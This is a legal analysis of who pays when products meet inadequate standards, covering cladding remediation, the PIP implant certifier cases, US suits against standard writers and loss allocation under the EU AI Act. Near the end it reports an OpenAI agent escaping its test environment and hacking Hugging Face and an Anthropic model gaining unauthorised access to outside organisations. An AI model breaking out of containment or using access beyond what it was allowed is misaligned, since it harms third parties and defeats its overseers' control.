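The parties often disagree about which standard the repair should meet. Building owners tend to want the block they paid for, one that complied with the regulations of its day. Developers offer to remove only the risk to life, which can cost much less, and point to PAS 9980, the government-backed guidance for assessing outside walls. That guidance relies heavily on a fire engineer's judgement, so each side hires its own engineer, and the two reach different conclusions. Apps calls the result "a years-long legal bunfight", during which nobody repairs the wall. As with the Irish protocol for crumbling blocks,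 how much someone receives depends on a second standard, written after the first one failed.

In October 2026 the government introduced another bill, the Building Safety (Remediation of Unsafe Cladding etc) Bill. Owners would have 12 months from its enactment to assess their walls and 15 months to produce a plan, with penalties of up to £500,000 and possible prison terms for deliberately refusing to repair without a reasonable excuse. Fire Safety Matters' *Remediation Bill confirmed in The Kings Speech* reports that the government also promised that developers and contractors who had paid for repairs would be able to pursue product makers properly. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *Building Safety Bill Tightens Liability But Delays May Persist* expect costs to become easier to recover, but expect some of the main causes of delay to remain.

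Apps has a similar doubt, because the Bill is aimed at owners who could act but refuse. Many others are waiting for money, specialist contractors or official approval. Approval was taking 33 weeks in October, according to *Cladding remediation backlog increases 12% as approvals slow* (Loc, 2026). Work had not started on 2,111 of the 4,732 blocks. Apps counted 25 new starts in the latest quarter, and at that pace work on the last block would begin in about 21 years. Meanwhile, campaigners say leaseholders are still using up their savings, according to *Building safety crisis drains leaseholder finances* (Loc, 2026).

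## Do certifiers, standard writers or governments ever have to pay?

Courts sometimes order certifiers to pay, and occasionally standard writers, but they almost never order a government to pay for approving a bad standard. Injured people usually sue these defendants because the maker has no money left. The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) went into liquidation on 30 March 2010, two weeks after inspectors uncovered its fraud. Women with its implants then sued TÜV Rheinland, the German notified body that had certified the implants.

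### Industrial silicone under a valid certificate

PIP sold around a million implants between 2001 and 2010, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). In the file it gave TÜV, PIP listed a medical silicone gel from the American company NuSil, but from October 2002 it also used a cheaper, unapproved industrial gel. Health authorities later advised women to have the implants removed, because they could rupture early and the gel caused inflammation.

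TÜV approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and kept renewing the approval until 2007. When EU law moved breast implants into the highest risk class, TÜV also had to examine their design. PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received its certificate 19 days later. These dates come from *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a judgment of the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court.

PIP committed fraud by making implants that did not match the design TÜV had approved, so no product standard was at fault. A gap in the inspection rules made the fraud easier. The medical devices directive allowed a notified body to make unannounced visits and test products, but did not require it to do so routinely. TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008 and announced all of them in advance.

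### What the EU Court decided in *Schmitt*

Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She claimed €40,000 from TÜV, arguing that if it had checked PIP's delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was using the wrong gel.

She lost in two German courts. The appeal court reasoned that TÜV's contract was with PIP, and that certification existed to get products onto the market lawfully rather than to protect patients. It also found that TÜV was not at fault, since regular announced visits were enough when nothing looked suspicious. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU's judges what the directive required.

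In its *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body has no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read the maker's business records. But it must act with all due diligence. If it has evidence that a device may not meet the legal requirements, it must take all the steps necessary to meet its obligations, because the judges said those obligations would otherwise be "a dead letter".

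The Court of Justice also held, contrary to the German appeal court, that notified bodies are there to protect the people who use the devices. Even so, the directive gave patients no right to compensation. It required certifiers to carry liability insurance, as the AI Act does for its notified bodies, but the Court did not think this was enough to create a claim. National law decides when a careless certifier must pay, as long as it treats such claims no worse than similar domestic ones and does not make them practically impossible.

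### The same audits in Germany and France

Schmitt lost again when her case returned to Germany. *Tort liability for standards development in the United States and European Union* (Verbruggen, 2019) summarises the 2017 ruling as holding that a certifier is not liable for injuries if the maker used the wrong material and fraudulently hid this from the certifier. However, in a 2020 case brought by a health insurer, the Federal Court of Justice accepted that patients can in principle claim against a notified body that carelessly breaks its duties under medical device law.

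French courts disagreed with one another for a decade.

| Date | Court | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Toulon commercial court | TÜV liable |
| July 2015 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court | No fault by TÜV |
| January 2017 | Toulon commercial court, other claimants | TÜV liable |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | 2015 ruling annulled, case sent to Paris |
| February 2021 | Aix-en-Provence appeal court, 2017 case | TÜV liable |
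| May 2021 | Paris appeal court, 2013 case | TÜV liable, but only from September 2006 |
| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, 2017 case | Fault confirmed, payment order annulled, case sent to Lyon |

The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence (2021) described its February 2021 decision as the first by any appeal court to hold TÜV liable. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2021) also held TÜV liable three months later, although Le Quotidien du Médecin reported that the court limited TÜV's responsibility to the period up to April 2010.

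Differences in law explain part of the gap between the two countries. French law makes anyone whose fault causes damage pay for it, so a patient needs no contract with the certifier. German law also requires either a contract that protects the patient or a rule meant to protect people like her.

The judges also had different facts before them, which probably mattered more. The German courts worked from a finding that TÜV never inspected PIP's business records. French judges, drawing on a criminal investigation, concluded that the auditors had checked the purchasing department between 2004 and 2009. In 2004 PIP bought no NuSil gel, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it, as many as in the previous three years. Staff deleted purchases of the unapproved gel from the database but left the NuSil entries alone, so an auditor could have seen that the NuSil orders were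 missing.

The Cour de cassation called this an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit. Such a visit would have exposed the fraud, because PIP's employees hid the unapproved gel only when they knew auditors were coming. Asking NuSil how much it had delivered would also have exposed it.

Like makers, TÜV defended itself by saying it had followed professional standards, in its case those for auditors, which call for periodic visits and sampling. It argued that matching gel orders against production meant sorting through many raw materials, old stock and cancelled orders. It added that PIP's reported rupture rate was about 0.04%, in line with other makers, until late 2009. The French judges did not accept that following audit standards excused missing a year without gel purchases, and they did not need the rupture figures to find fault.

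In *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023), TÜV Rheinland blames a "large-scale and particularly sophisticated fraud". It points out that the criminal courts recognised the company as one of PIP's victims, a finding that became final in 2018. That is correct, and compatible with the civil judgments, because a company can be deceived and still have been careless.

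### What the women received

In 2013 the Toulon court ordered TÜV to pay €53 million to six distributors and about 1,600 women, according to DW's *French court rules against regulator TUV Rhineland*. Each woman was to get an advance of €3,400, pending medical reports. When TÜV won in 2015, the women technically had to return the money, though Le Quotidien du Médecin quoted TÜV's side as saying that nobody had yet decided whether to ask for it.

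The 2021 ruling in Aix awarded €3,000 to each claimant. DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021) reported that the case involved more than 13,000 women. In 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding of fault but annulled the payment order. The appeal judges had blamed TÜV for implants sold since April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the anomaly dated from 2004. The Lyon court then had to decide the compensation again, and TÜV said it could appeal again.

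Claimants have continued to do better in French courts than in German ones. Implant Register reported that in January 2024 a French court ordered TÜV to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, mostly from Britain, an average of over €16,500 each. TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. The Cour de cassation ruled on PIP again that January and in June. In *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025) interpret those decisions to mean that a certifier can be liable for failing to make surprise inspections when the facts called for them.

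The EU also tightened the inspection rules. In September 2013 the Commission adopted a recommendation on notified bodies' audits, including unannounced ones (reproduced in Martinelli, 2014, *Audits and assesments performed by notified bodies*). Since 2021, EU law has required a surprise audit of medical device makers at least once every five years. But in July 2026 TÜV-Verband, the German association of TÜV inspection companies, warned in an open letter, announced in its *Medizinprodukte*, that a Commission reform would largely abolish unannounced audits. The association's members earn money from audits, but the PIP case is good evidence for its argument, because PIP's employees cleared away the gel before each announced visit.

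### When the certificate is accurate

Unlike PIP's victims, the parents of the baby in the certified cot cannot point to anything the notified body should have noticed, because it measured the gaps and they were 70 millimetres wide, as the standard allowed.

The directive in *Schmitt* makes their position harder still, because it provided that notified bodies "must presume" a quality system to be adequate if it followed the relevant harmonised standards. A certifier that accepted such a system did what the law required, even if the standard was bad.

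An injured person could still argue that a certifier has to act if it keeps receiving reports of injuries from a product that meets the standard. The duty that the Court of Justice described arises when evidence suggests that a device may break the directive's requirements, and a device can break them while meeting the standard. No court has decided this point, and the argument would help only people injured after the certifier had heard about earlier accidents.

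Outside medical devices, courts have been most willing to make certifiers pay when the certifiers broke their own procedures or invited the public to trust them. The Dutch supreme court held a certifier liable to a strawberry farmer for breaking its own pest control protocol. In 1969, a California court allowed a claim against the publisher behind the Good Housekeeping seal that shoes it had certified were dangerously slippery. The judges thought that a company that lends its reputation to sell a product cannot easily avoid responsibility for it.

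*Hempstead v. General Fire Extinguisher*, an American case from 1967, is the case most like the cot. A fire extinguisher exploded and injured a worker. Underwriters Laboratories had tested the design for a fee, against its own standard, and let the maker put its label on the product. As Verbruggen explains, the court considered that the laboratory knew or should have known what construction would have avoided the hazard. The laboratory had correctly certified that the design met the standard, but this did not protect it because it had also written the standard.

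### American lawsuits against standard writers

Most standard writers do not test or label products, and people hurt by their standards usually lose when they sue. These people cannot use the rules on defective products, because a standards body does not make or sell the product. They have to prove negligence, which first requires showing that the standards body owed them a duty of care. In the United States a judge decides whether that duty existed, often before any jury hears how bad the standard was.

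| Case | What went wrong | Duty to the injured person? | What weighed most |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beasock* (New York, 1985) | Truck tyre fitted to the wrong rim | No | The association did not require or monitor use of its standard |
| *Meyers* (New Jersey, 1987) | Dive into a shallow pool | No | No power over pool makers |
| *King* (Alabama, 1990) | Dive from a jump board | Yes | It wrote the standard with consumers' safety in mind |
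| *Snyder* (New Jersey, 1996) | HIV from a blood transfusion | Yes | It inspected and accredited blood banks |
| *N.N.V.* (California, 1999) | HIV from a blood transfusion | No | Experts disagreed about the tests |
| *Grinnell* (Louisiana, 1999) | Warehouse fire | No | No power over builders |
| *Meneely* (Washington, 2000) | Dive from a jump board | Yes | It knew of the danger and left the standard alone |
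| *Lockman* (Georgia, 2010) | Dive into a home pool | No | No power over the builder, who had not used the standard |

Most of these results depended on how much control the defendant had. In *Beasock*, the tyre association's dimensions had become the industry norm, but the association did not make anyone follow them, so the widow of a worker who died inflating a tyre had no claim against it. In *Grinnell*, an insurer's claim for more than $27 million against a fire safety body failed for the same reason. The judge there also worried about exposing a non-profit organisation to enormous claims from people it had never dealt with.

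The two New Jersey cases fit this pattern. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), the pool institute could not penalise members who ignored its standards. In *Snyder*, the American Association of Blood Banks inspected its members every year, and a blood bank that failed could lose its state licence. Patients had no way to check the blood. The state's supreme court found that the association had sought this responsibility, and upheld an award of more than $400,000 because it had not recommended a test that might have screened out infected blood.

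*King v. National Spa and Pool Institute* (1990) is harder to explain by control. Kenneth Halpern broke his neck diving into a home pool and died months later. The defendant was the same institute that had won in *Meyers*, and it had no more power over pool makers than before. But the Supreme Court of Alabama held that once the institute chose to write standards for consumers' safety, it had to write them carefully. This ruling only allowed the claim to go ahead. According to *Trade Association Tort Liability*, a federal court in Florida took the same approach after Hurricane Andrew tore off roofs in 1992, in a case against a plywood association whose standards covered how to nail roofs down.

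The Alabama reasoning is closer to how standards work, since manufacturers routinely follow them without being forced to. Verbruggen makes the same criticism of the control test. But the Alabama reasoning could expose nearly every standards committee to lawsuits, because nearly every safety standard exists to protect somebody.

*Meneely* was the worst outcome for a standard writer. In the early 1970s the pool institute commissioned a study which found that tall, athletic young men risked serious injury when diving from one type of board into one type of pool. Its standard still permitted that combination. The institute started a campaign telling divers to "steer up" on entering the water, according to the court's opinion, which Syfert reproduces. In 1991 a 16-year-old used that combination and was paralysed. The institute owed $6.6 million, and that award and settlements in other cases pushed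 it into insolvency.

The institute emerged from bankruptcy in 2004 and later won *Lockman*. The pool's builder was not a member and did not say he had used the institute's standard. He had worked from drawings on the box of a pool liner, according to Pool & Spa News' *Lawsuit Against APSP, S.R. Smith Dismissed*. Even where a standard writer may owe a duty, the claimant has to show that the standard contributed to the injury.

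### Taking the wrong side of a scientific debate

The California judges in *N.N.V.* refused to impose a duty on the same blood bank association for the same failure as in *Snyder*. They thought that experts did not yet agree on whether the available tests worked, and that rejecting healthy blood could leave patients without transfusions. The association had to weigh safety against supply, and the judges did not want to punish it for its choice. They also feared that liability would discourage open debate and make associations reluctant to revise old standards.

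That last fear is reasonable, because a revision can look like an admission that the old text was wrong. But a committee that can never be sued also has less reason to reopen a standard when injury reports arrive, and the pool institute had about two decades to do so. One compromise, which Verbruggen attributes to the legal scholar Heidt, would protect standard writers who act in good faith but not those who abuse the process.

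An AI standards committee in the United States could make a reasonably strong *N.N.V.* argument today, since experts still disagree about how to test the most capable models. Its position would be much weaker if it had seen a study of a specific danger and kept a clause that allowed that danger, as the pool institute did.

### European standard writers

CEN and CENELEC are private associations under Belgian law, and ETSI is one under French law, so national courts would hear claims against them. There have been almost none. A study for the Commission in 2000 found just one injury-law claim against France's standards body, AFNOR, over paving that had met an AFNOR standard. The paving cracked in a severe winter, local authorities and contractors held the manufacturer liable, and the manufacturer sued AFNOR for writing an inadequate standard. The Paris administrative court rejected the claim,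 so the manufacturer bore the loss. The court held that a standard cannot cover every characteristic of a product, and noted that AFNOR had amended the text once it knew of the problem.

The best-known European ruling against a standard writer protected a manufacturer from a standard that was too strict. The Italian company Fra.bo sold copper pipe fittings in Germany with a certificate from DVGW, a private gas and water association. DVGW then added a test that exposed the fittings to water at 110°C for 3,000 hours, and withdrew the certificate when Fra.bo did not reapply. Because German law treated DVGW's certificate as proof of compliance, the Court of Justice held in 2012 that EU rules on free movement of goods applied to DVGW. A German court then found DVGW liable to Fra.bo because it could not show why the test needed 3,000 hours. A standards committee may therefore have more reason to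 fear a lawsuit for adopting a stricter test than for keeping a lax one.

Standards bodies prepare for the risk of liability. Several have bought liability insurance, and the Dutch body NEN requires the parties it works for to reimburse it if outsiders sue. Britain's BSI once seemed to accept a duty of care to anyone relying on its standards, but has since dropped that wording. The Donegal homeowners' case against Ireland's NSAI may show how well these precautions work.

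### Suing an American agency

American law protects federal agencies more than it does private associations. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States for its employees' negligence, but it excludes claims over a "discretionary function", which broadly means a decision that involves a policy choice. Deciding how strict to make a safety standard usually involves such a choice.

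In 1953 the US Supreme Court applied the exclusion to the 1947 explosion of government fertiliser in the port of Texas City, which killed more than 500 people. Federal officials had written the specifications for making and bagging the fertiliser. The Court held, by four votes to three, that these were policy decisions for which nobody could sue. Congress later passed a special law to compensate the victims.

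In 1984 the Court extended this protection to safety certification. A fire on a Boeing 707 near Paris had killed 124 people, and the claimants said regulators had approved the aircraft with a lavatory waste bin that did not meet the fire rules. The regulators had only spot-checked the maker's work. The Court held that deciding how thoroughly to check, with limited staff, was a policy choice.

The protection does not apply when an official has no choice to make. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), a baby caught polio from an oral vaccine, and his family alleged that officials had licensed it without first receiving test data that the regulations required. The Court let the claim proceed because officials have no discretion to skip a required step. A victim therefore has a chance of recovering damages if an agency failed to apply its standard, but almost none if the standard itself was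 inadequate.

### Could the EU owe damages for citing a bad standard?

No EU court has awarded damages to a person injured by a product built to an inadequate harmonised standard. Lawyers can still argue for such damages, because the Commission chooses which standards to cite. Gennari's *IoT Standards in the EU* asks whether the Commission or the standards bodies would be liable for a standard that is not safe enough, and notes that the Court of Justice did not directly answer this in *James Elliott*, the Irish pyrite case.

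That judgment made cited standards part of EU law. The Court of Justice relied on it in March 2024 in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (C-588/21 P). Two non-profit organisations had asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on detecting nickel, and the Commission had refused, citing copyright. The Court annulled the refusal because people must be able to read the law that affects them, including the rules meant to protect their health.

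The Court has not held that the EU must pay for mistakes in a standard that is part of EU law. Both judgments relied on the Commission's control over the standards, which helps a claimant show that the EU shares responsibility for the text. But legislators do not automatically owe damages for bad laws, so the claimant would still have to meet the ordinary conditions for EU liability.

An EU institution can be liable for damages under Article 340 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union and the case law on it. The institution must have seriously breached a rule that gives rights to individuals, and the breach must have directly caused the damage. Where the institution has discretion, it must have manifestly and gravely exceeded the limits of that discretion.

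Suppose a French forestry worker lost an arm in a chipper that went on sale in early 2014, while the Commission was still considering France's objection to the standard. This would be about the strongest case against the Commission in the record, since it had known of deaths since 2012 and took 29 months to act. Its lawyers would reply that the law sets no deadline and that it had to consult national officials. They would also argue that the maker could have built a safer machine, which weakens the causal link between the delay and the injury.

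The hardest condition to meet may be that the rule must give rights to individuals. In *Schmitt*, the Court of Justice relied on an earlier case about bank customers who blamed the supervisor for their losses, and repeated that a law can aim to protect people without giving them a claim when supervisors fail. The machinery rules aim to protect workers, but do not expressly entitle them to compensation if the Commission cites a poor standard.

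The case of Christoph Klein, a German inhaler manufacturer, suggests how hard these cases are to win. Germany banned his inhaler and notified the European Commission, which never took the decision that the medical devices directive required. EU judges accepted that this was a serious breach, but Klein lost in 2018, after years in court, because he could not prove that the Commission's failure to act had caused his losses.

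A national government may be easier to hold liable, because domestic law sometimes makes the state directly responsible. In December 2026 a German court held the federal government liable for Covid vaccine injury claims, according to Euronews' *German court says federal government liable for COVID vaccine injury claims* (2026). That case concerned vaccines rather than a technical standard, so it is at most a comparison.

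Governments have more often paid because ministers or legislators decided to, as Congress did after Texas City. Ireland is spending billions on homes with crumbling blocks, and England on homes with dangerous cladding, although no court has found either state liable for the rules that allowed these materials. Homeowners could show ministers whole streets of ruined houses and march in large numbers. Britain's hip implant patients could do neither, and they have no such scheme.

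## Who would carry the loss under the EU's AI Act?

The AI Act gives nobody a right to compensation. It lets authorities make a provider correct a harmful system and sometimes fine the provider. But whether anyone has to pay the people already harmed depends on other laws, which the Act's preamble leaves in place.

Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amending regulation from a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, shows that the July 2026 amendments did not change Articles 31, 41, 79 or 82, which cover notified bodies, common specifications and systems that present a risk. The amendments added passages to Articles 40 and 43, on standards and conformity assessment, and added Articles 75a to 75d, which let the AI Office investigate and fine some providers directly. They also moved machinery to a list of products to which most of the Act does not directly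 apply, so machinery law would govern a robot lawnmower steered by AI.

### Two compliant systems in 2029

Suppose that by 2029 CEN and CENELEC have finished their AI standards and the Commission has cited them all. A software firm launches a tool that ranks job applicants. The standards require tests for unequal treatment by sex, age and ethnic origin, and the tool passes. No clause covers gaps in employment, and the tool marks down people who spent a year off work, many because of illness.

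Another firm launches skin-cancer software for hospitals, and the software also passes every prescribed test. Then new phone cameras start to smooth skin automatically, and the software misses melanomas in the photographs patients send in.

The AI Act's high-risk rules take effect for hiring tools in December 2027. A system first sold before the rules apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly, so a private employer could still be using an older hiring tool in 2029 that never had to meet them. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities, however, must comply by 2 August 2030.

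### What the provider has to correct

Under Article 40, both systems count as meeting the Act's requirements to the extent that the cited standards cover those requirements. If someone notices the pattern in the hiring tool, a market surveillance authority (the national body that polices products after sale) can evaluate the tool and reach one of two conclusions.

| | The tool breaks the Act (Article 79) | The tool complies but presents a risk (Article 82) |
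|---|---|---|
| Time for the provider to act | At most 15 working days | Set by the authority |
| Review by the rest of the EU | Three months for objections, with a Commission decision within six months if there are any | No fixed time |
| Effect on the standard | If the standard is to blame, the Commission must start the formal objection procedure | None stated |
| Fine for the original sale | Possible | No |

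To conclude that the tool breaks the Act, the authority has to rebut the presumption of conformity. It could argue that providers must examine their data for bias and that the standard's tests were too narrow to satisfy that duty. Rebutting the presumption is harder than using Article 82, but it does more for people affected by other tools because it can lead to the standard being corrected.

Article 82 applies when the authority accepts that the provider did everything the Act required. According to the European Commission's *Article 82*, the authority first consults the national body that protects the right at stake, here probably the equality body. It must then require the provider or another responsible firm to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. The provider must correct every affected copy it has supplied anywhere in the EU. It might retrain the tool, stop it from reading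 employment dates or take it off the market.

This is better for users than the French wood chipper case, where employers had to pay to make old machines safe. However, the order covers only the system the authority evaluated. A competitor whose tool meets the same standard and has the same fault can keep selling it until an authority investigates that tool too.

The skin-cancer software would probably be handled under EU medical device law instead. Article 74 replaces these procedures with those of the product's own law where that law gives equivalent protection, and medical device law has its own rules for devices that present an unacceptable risk.

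### Could the provider be fined?

A provider cannot be fined under the Act for having sold a compliant system. It can be fined for ignoring an order to correct the system, and the size of the fine depends on who gave the order.

Article 99 lists the breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Article 82 is not on the list, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text of the Act, shows. Member states must still set penalties for any breach of the Act, so each country decides the penalty for disobeying its own authority.

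The AI Office has stronger powers over systems built on a general-purpose model from the same provider. If a company like OpenAI provided the hiring tool and ran it on its own model, the AI Office could fine the company up to the €15 million or 3% limit for breaching any applicable provision, including those that Article 99 leaves out. The Office could also add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day of delay.

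Fines for smaller firms are capped at the lower of the two limits instead of the higher. A start-up with a turnover of €2 million could be fined at most €60,000 under Article 99, which may be less than the cost of rebuilding its tool. The authority could still press the firm to fix the tool by taking it off the market.

If the authority instead used Article 79 and proved that the tool broke the Act, a fine for the original breach would be possible. A fine seems unlikely for a firm that relied on a cited standard in good faith, because authorities must consider whether a breach was intentional or negligent. Fines also don't compensate the rejected applicants, and those the AI Office collects from AI providers go into the EU budget.

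### How long could correction take?

Software is much quicker to change than a wood chipper. A provider could probably stop its tool from reading employment dates and test the result within weeks. If the change counts as a substantial modification, the tool needs a new conformity assessment, which the hiring firm would do itself. The medical firm might have to wait for a notified body to assess its tool.

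Discovering the problem is likely to take longer. An applicant sees only their own rejection and cannot compare it with thousands of others. Employers see the rankings but have little reason to look into what happened to the lowest-ranked applicants. Even after someone complains, the authority has to evaluate the tool and consult the equality body, and Article 82 sets no deadline for either step.

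A provider might also refuse to act. Under Article 79, as reproduced on ai-act-law.eu, if a firm does not correct a system in time, the authority must ban, restrict, withdraw or recall it. Article 82 has no matching sentence. The EU's general market surveillance law allows similar steps against risky products, though a provider could dispute how far it covers a risk to equal treatment rather than to safety.

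A reasonable guess is that the correction would come a year or two after the hiring tool first causes harm. That would be faster than the 29 months the Commission took just to decide on the chipper standard, but applicants would lose job opportunities throughout.

### What the employer and the hospital would pay

Some rejected applicants would have a better claim against the employer, as deployer of the hiring tool, than against the provider. Long illness can count as a disability in EU equality law, which bars selection methods that put disabled people at a particular disadvantage without good justification. In a 1990 case about a pregnant job applicant, the Court of Justice held that liability for discrimination does not depend on the employer's fault. An employer could therefore owe compensation even if it bought a compliant tool and used it as instructed. Whether it could recover the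 money from the provider would depend on their contract.

Compensation might be small. German law, for example, caps it at three months' salary for an applicant who would not have got the job even without the discrimination. An applicant whose employment gap came from a year of travel would probably get nothing.

Article 86 of the AI Act helps applicants a little, because they can ask the employer to explain the tool's role and the main elements of the decision. They can complain to an authority under Article 85 only if they have grounds to think someone broke the Act, which is hard to show when the tool complies. An authority could still act on their information.

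The hospital's position is easier. It owes compensation if its staff were careless, for example by ignoring several missed melanomas, but a doctor who reasonably relied on compliant software may not have been careless. The patient could then claim against the provider under the new product liability rules. The provider might argue that nobody could have known about the problem with the cameras at launch, but it may still be liable if it could have sent an update once the problem was discoverable.

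### Certifiers, committees and the Commission

No certifier would share the loss from the hiring tool, because Article 43 lets the provider assess the tool without a notified body. The Commission can change this by adopting further rules, but it would have to consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have enough staff.

Under medical device law, a notified body would normally have to assess the skin-cancer software, and it would also check the software against the AI Act's requirements. Article 31 of the Act requires notified bodies to carry appropriate liability insurance unless their state assumes the liability. But the insurer would probably owe nothing if the notified body had checked the software properly against the standards.

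A 2026 amendment makes an exception for some systems that need an outside assessment and run on the provider's own general-purpose model. The AI Office is responsible for assessing these systems, and the notified body acts "on behalf of the Commission". Someone harmed because of a careless assessment could therefore argue that the EU should pay. No court has considered this argument, and it would not help if the assessment was careful and only the standard was inadequate.

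CEN and CENELEC face no fines under the Act. Article 40 requires the Commission to ask them for evidence that they did their best to produce clear standards that meet the Act's aims, but it gives injured people no claim if that effort was poor.

The Commission's one tool against a missing or weak standard is to write its own common specifications, which would not help quickly. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, it may adopt them if standards neglect fundamental rights, but only where it has published no reference to a standard covering the same requirement. A cited standard therefore blocks common specifications even if it overlooks employment gaps, and the Commission would apparently have to withdraw the citation first.

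### A frontier model that followed the Code

Suppose that a developer of one of the most capable models signs and follows the Code of Practice. Its model runs an agent that thousands of small firms and households use to manage their computers. A routine software update then causes the agent to delete files and backups across Europe.

The Code requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the model. Developers must also look for other systemic risks, but an ordinary fault shared by thousands of computers is easy to overlook beside those four.

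Developers may use the Code to show that they meet their obligations until a harmonised standard exists, and the Commission must consider commitments made under it when setting a fine. But following the Code creates no presumption of conformity that the Commission would have to rebut before questioning the developer. The 2026 amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve a code and give it general validity across the EU.

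As with Article 82, a developer that keeps its commitments under the Code may still have to fix its model at its own expense. Under Article 93, the Commission can request measures to reduce a systemic risk if its own evaluation gives serious and substantiated reason for concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

### What the Commission did in late 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal information requests three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that in September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said in response to a question about OpenAI's agents that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases.

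Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) then reported that the AI Office had requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic. *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary on the AI incident tracker Bot Mutiny, describes the two cases. An OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office sent its requests after finding that the documents the companies had voluntarily disclosed were insufficient.

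*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to these incidents. One likely reason is Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. If a model harms outsiders during a test, its developer can argue that the Act did not yet apply. The exclusion does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but a developer whose agent breaks out of a laboratory test did not intend to run a real-world test.

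By late November the Commission had also asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It had not announced a fine or recall by then. Neither would compensate Hugging Face, which would need a settlement or a lawsuit for that.

### Which losses nobody has to cover

Product liability would cover only part of the damage from the agent that deleted files, because the 2024 directive excludes purely financial loss and damage to anything used only for work.

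| Loss | Claim under the 2024 directive? |
|---|---|
| A shop cannot trade for three days | No |
| An accountant loses her clients' files | No, because she used them for work |
| A family loses its photographs | Yes |
| A clinic loses its records and a patient suffers an injury as a result | Yes, if the patient can prove the link |
| A factory's control system fails and ruins a machine | No, if the factory used the machine only for work |

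Businesses would probably suffer the largest losses. Those that bought the agent have a contract with the seller, but software contracts often cap the seller's liability at the fees paid, much as Irish Asphalt tried to do with its stone. Businesses that did not buy the agent, such as a supplier whose customer suddenly stopped ordering, have no contract with the seller.

### What the withdrawn directive would have changed

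In September 2022 the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier. Each country would have kept its own rules on fault, but courts could have ordered the provider or user of a high-risk system to disclose evidence, and presumed a breach of duty if it refused. Once a claimant had shown a relevant fault, courts could also have presumed, under certain conditions, that the fault had caused the AI system's output. The proposal covered every kind of damage that national law recognised, including financial loss and discrimination.

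The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement, and it did so later that year.

The withdrawal matters less when a standard is inadequate than when a firm has breached it. The proposal still required fault, and a claimant suing the provider of a high-risk system would have had to show a breach of particular AI Act requirements. The hiring firm met the cited standards, so the law would have presumed no breach. Applicants would have gained more from the power to obtain evidence, which might have included an email showing that an engineer had noticed the effect of employment gaps.

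The accountant would have gained even less. The disclosure rule covered only high-risk systems, and for other systems courts could have presumed a causal link only if they found it excessively difficult for the claimant to prove one.

National law now governs these claims, so the results vary by country. In France a shop could win damages for lost sales if it proved that the developer was at fault. In Germany it would usually also need to show that the developer broke a rule meant to protect businesses like it, and German courts have not yet decided whether the AI Act contains such rules. Since courts normally apply the law of the country where the damage happened, one faulty agent could lead to claims under the laws of all 27 member states.

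An amendment to the EU's law on collective actions, which took effect on 27 July 2026, also lets consumer organisations sue over breaches of the AI Act. But they can sue only if there has been a breach, and they act for consumers, so this would not help the shop either.

### Does the leftover harm stay with the public?

Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* interprets the Act through a principle from safety regulation, that a provider must make risks as low as reasonably practicable. This means reducing them until the cost of going further would grossly exceed the benefit. Some harm remains even when everyone complies, and regulators and society tolerate it because the system is useful.

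This is a good justification for risks that someone has identified and weighed, but not for hazards that the standards omit. Nobody decided, for example, that faster diagnosis justified missing melanomas in smoothed photographs. Teichmann also points out that the Act sets no numerical limits for harms such as bias or loss of privacy, and leaves standards bodies and regulators to work out acceptable levels over time. If a committee never considers employment gaps, the public bears the resulting risk without anyone having judged it acceptable.

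The best argument for holding the provider responsible is that its duties continue after the sale. It must monitor its system in use and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days and sooner for deaths. It must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and take corrective action, according to *CHAPTER IX*, the law firm Hannes Snellman's copy of the Act's articles on these duties. On this view, a hazard missing from the standard becomes the provider's responsibility as soon as it causes harm.

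The reply is largely right about the skin-cancer software. Hospitals will eventually find the cancers it missed, the provider will have to act, and injured patients can claim compensation. The provider then bears much of the loss, but patients who cannot prove that an earlier diagnosis would have helped will still bear their own.

The duty to report is much weaker in the other two cases. The Act defines a serious incident as one that causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The hiring firm could say in good faith that it knew of no such breach. Purely financial loss is not included, so three days without trade at thousands of shops might not require a report.

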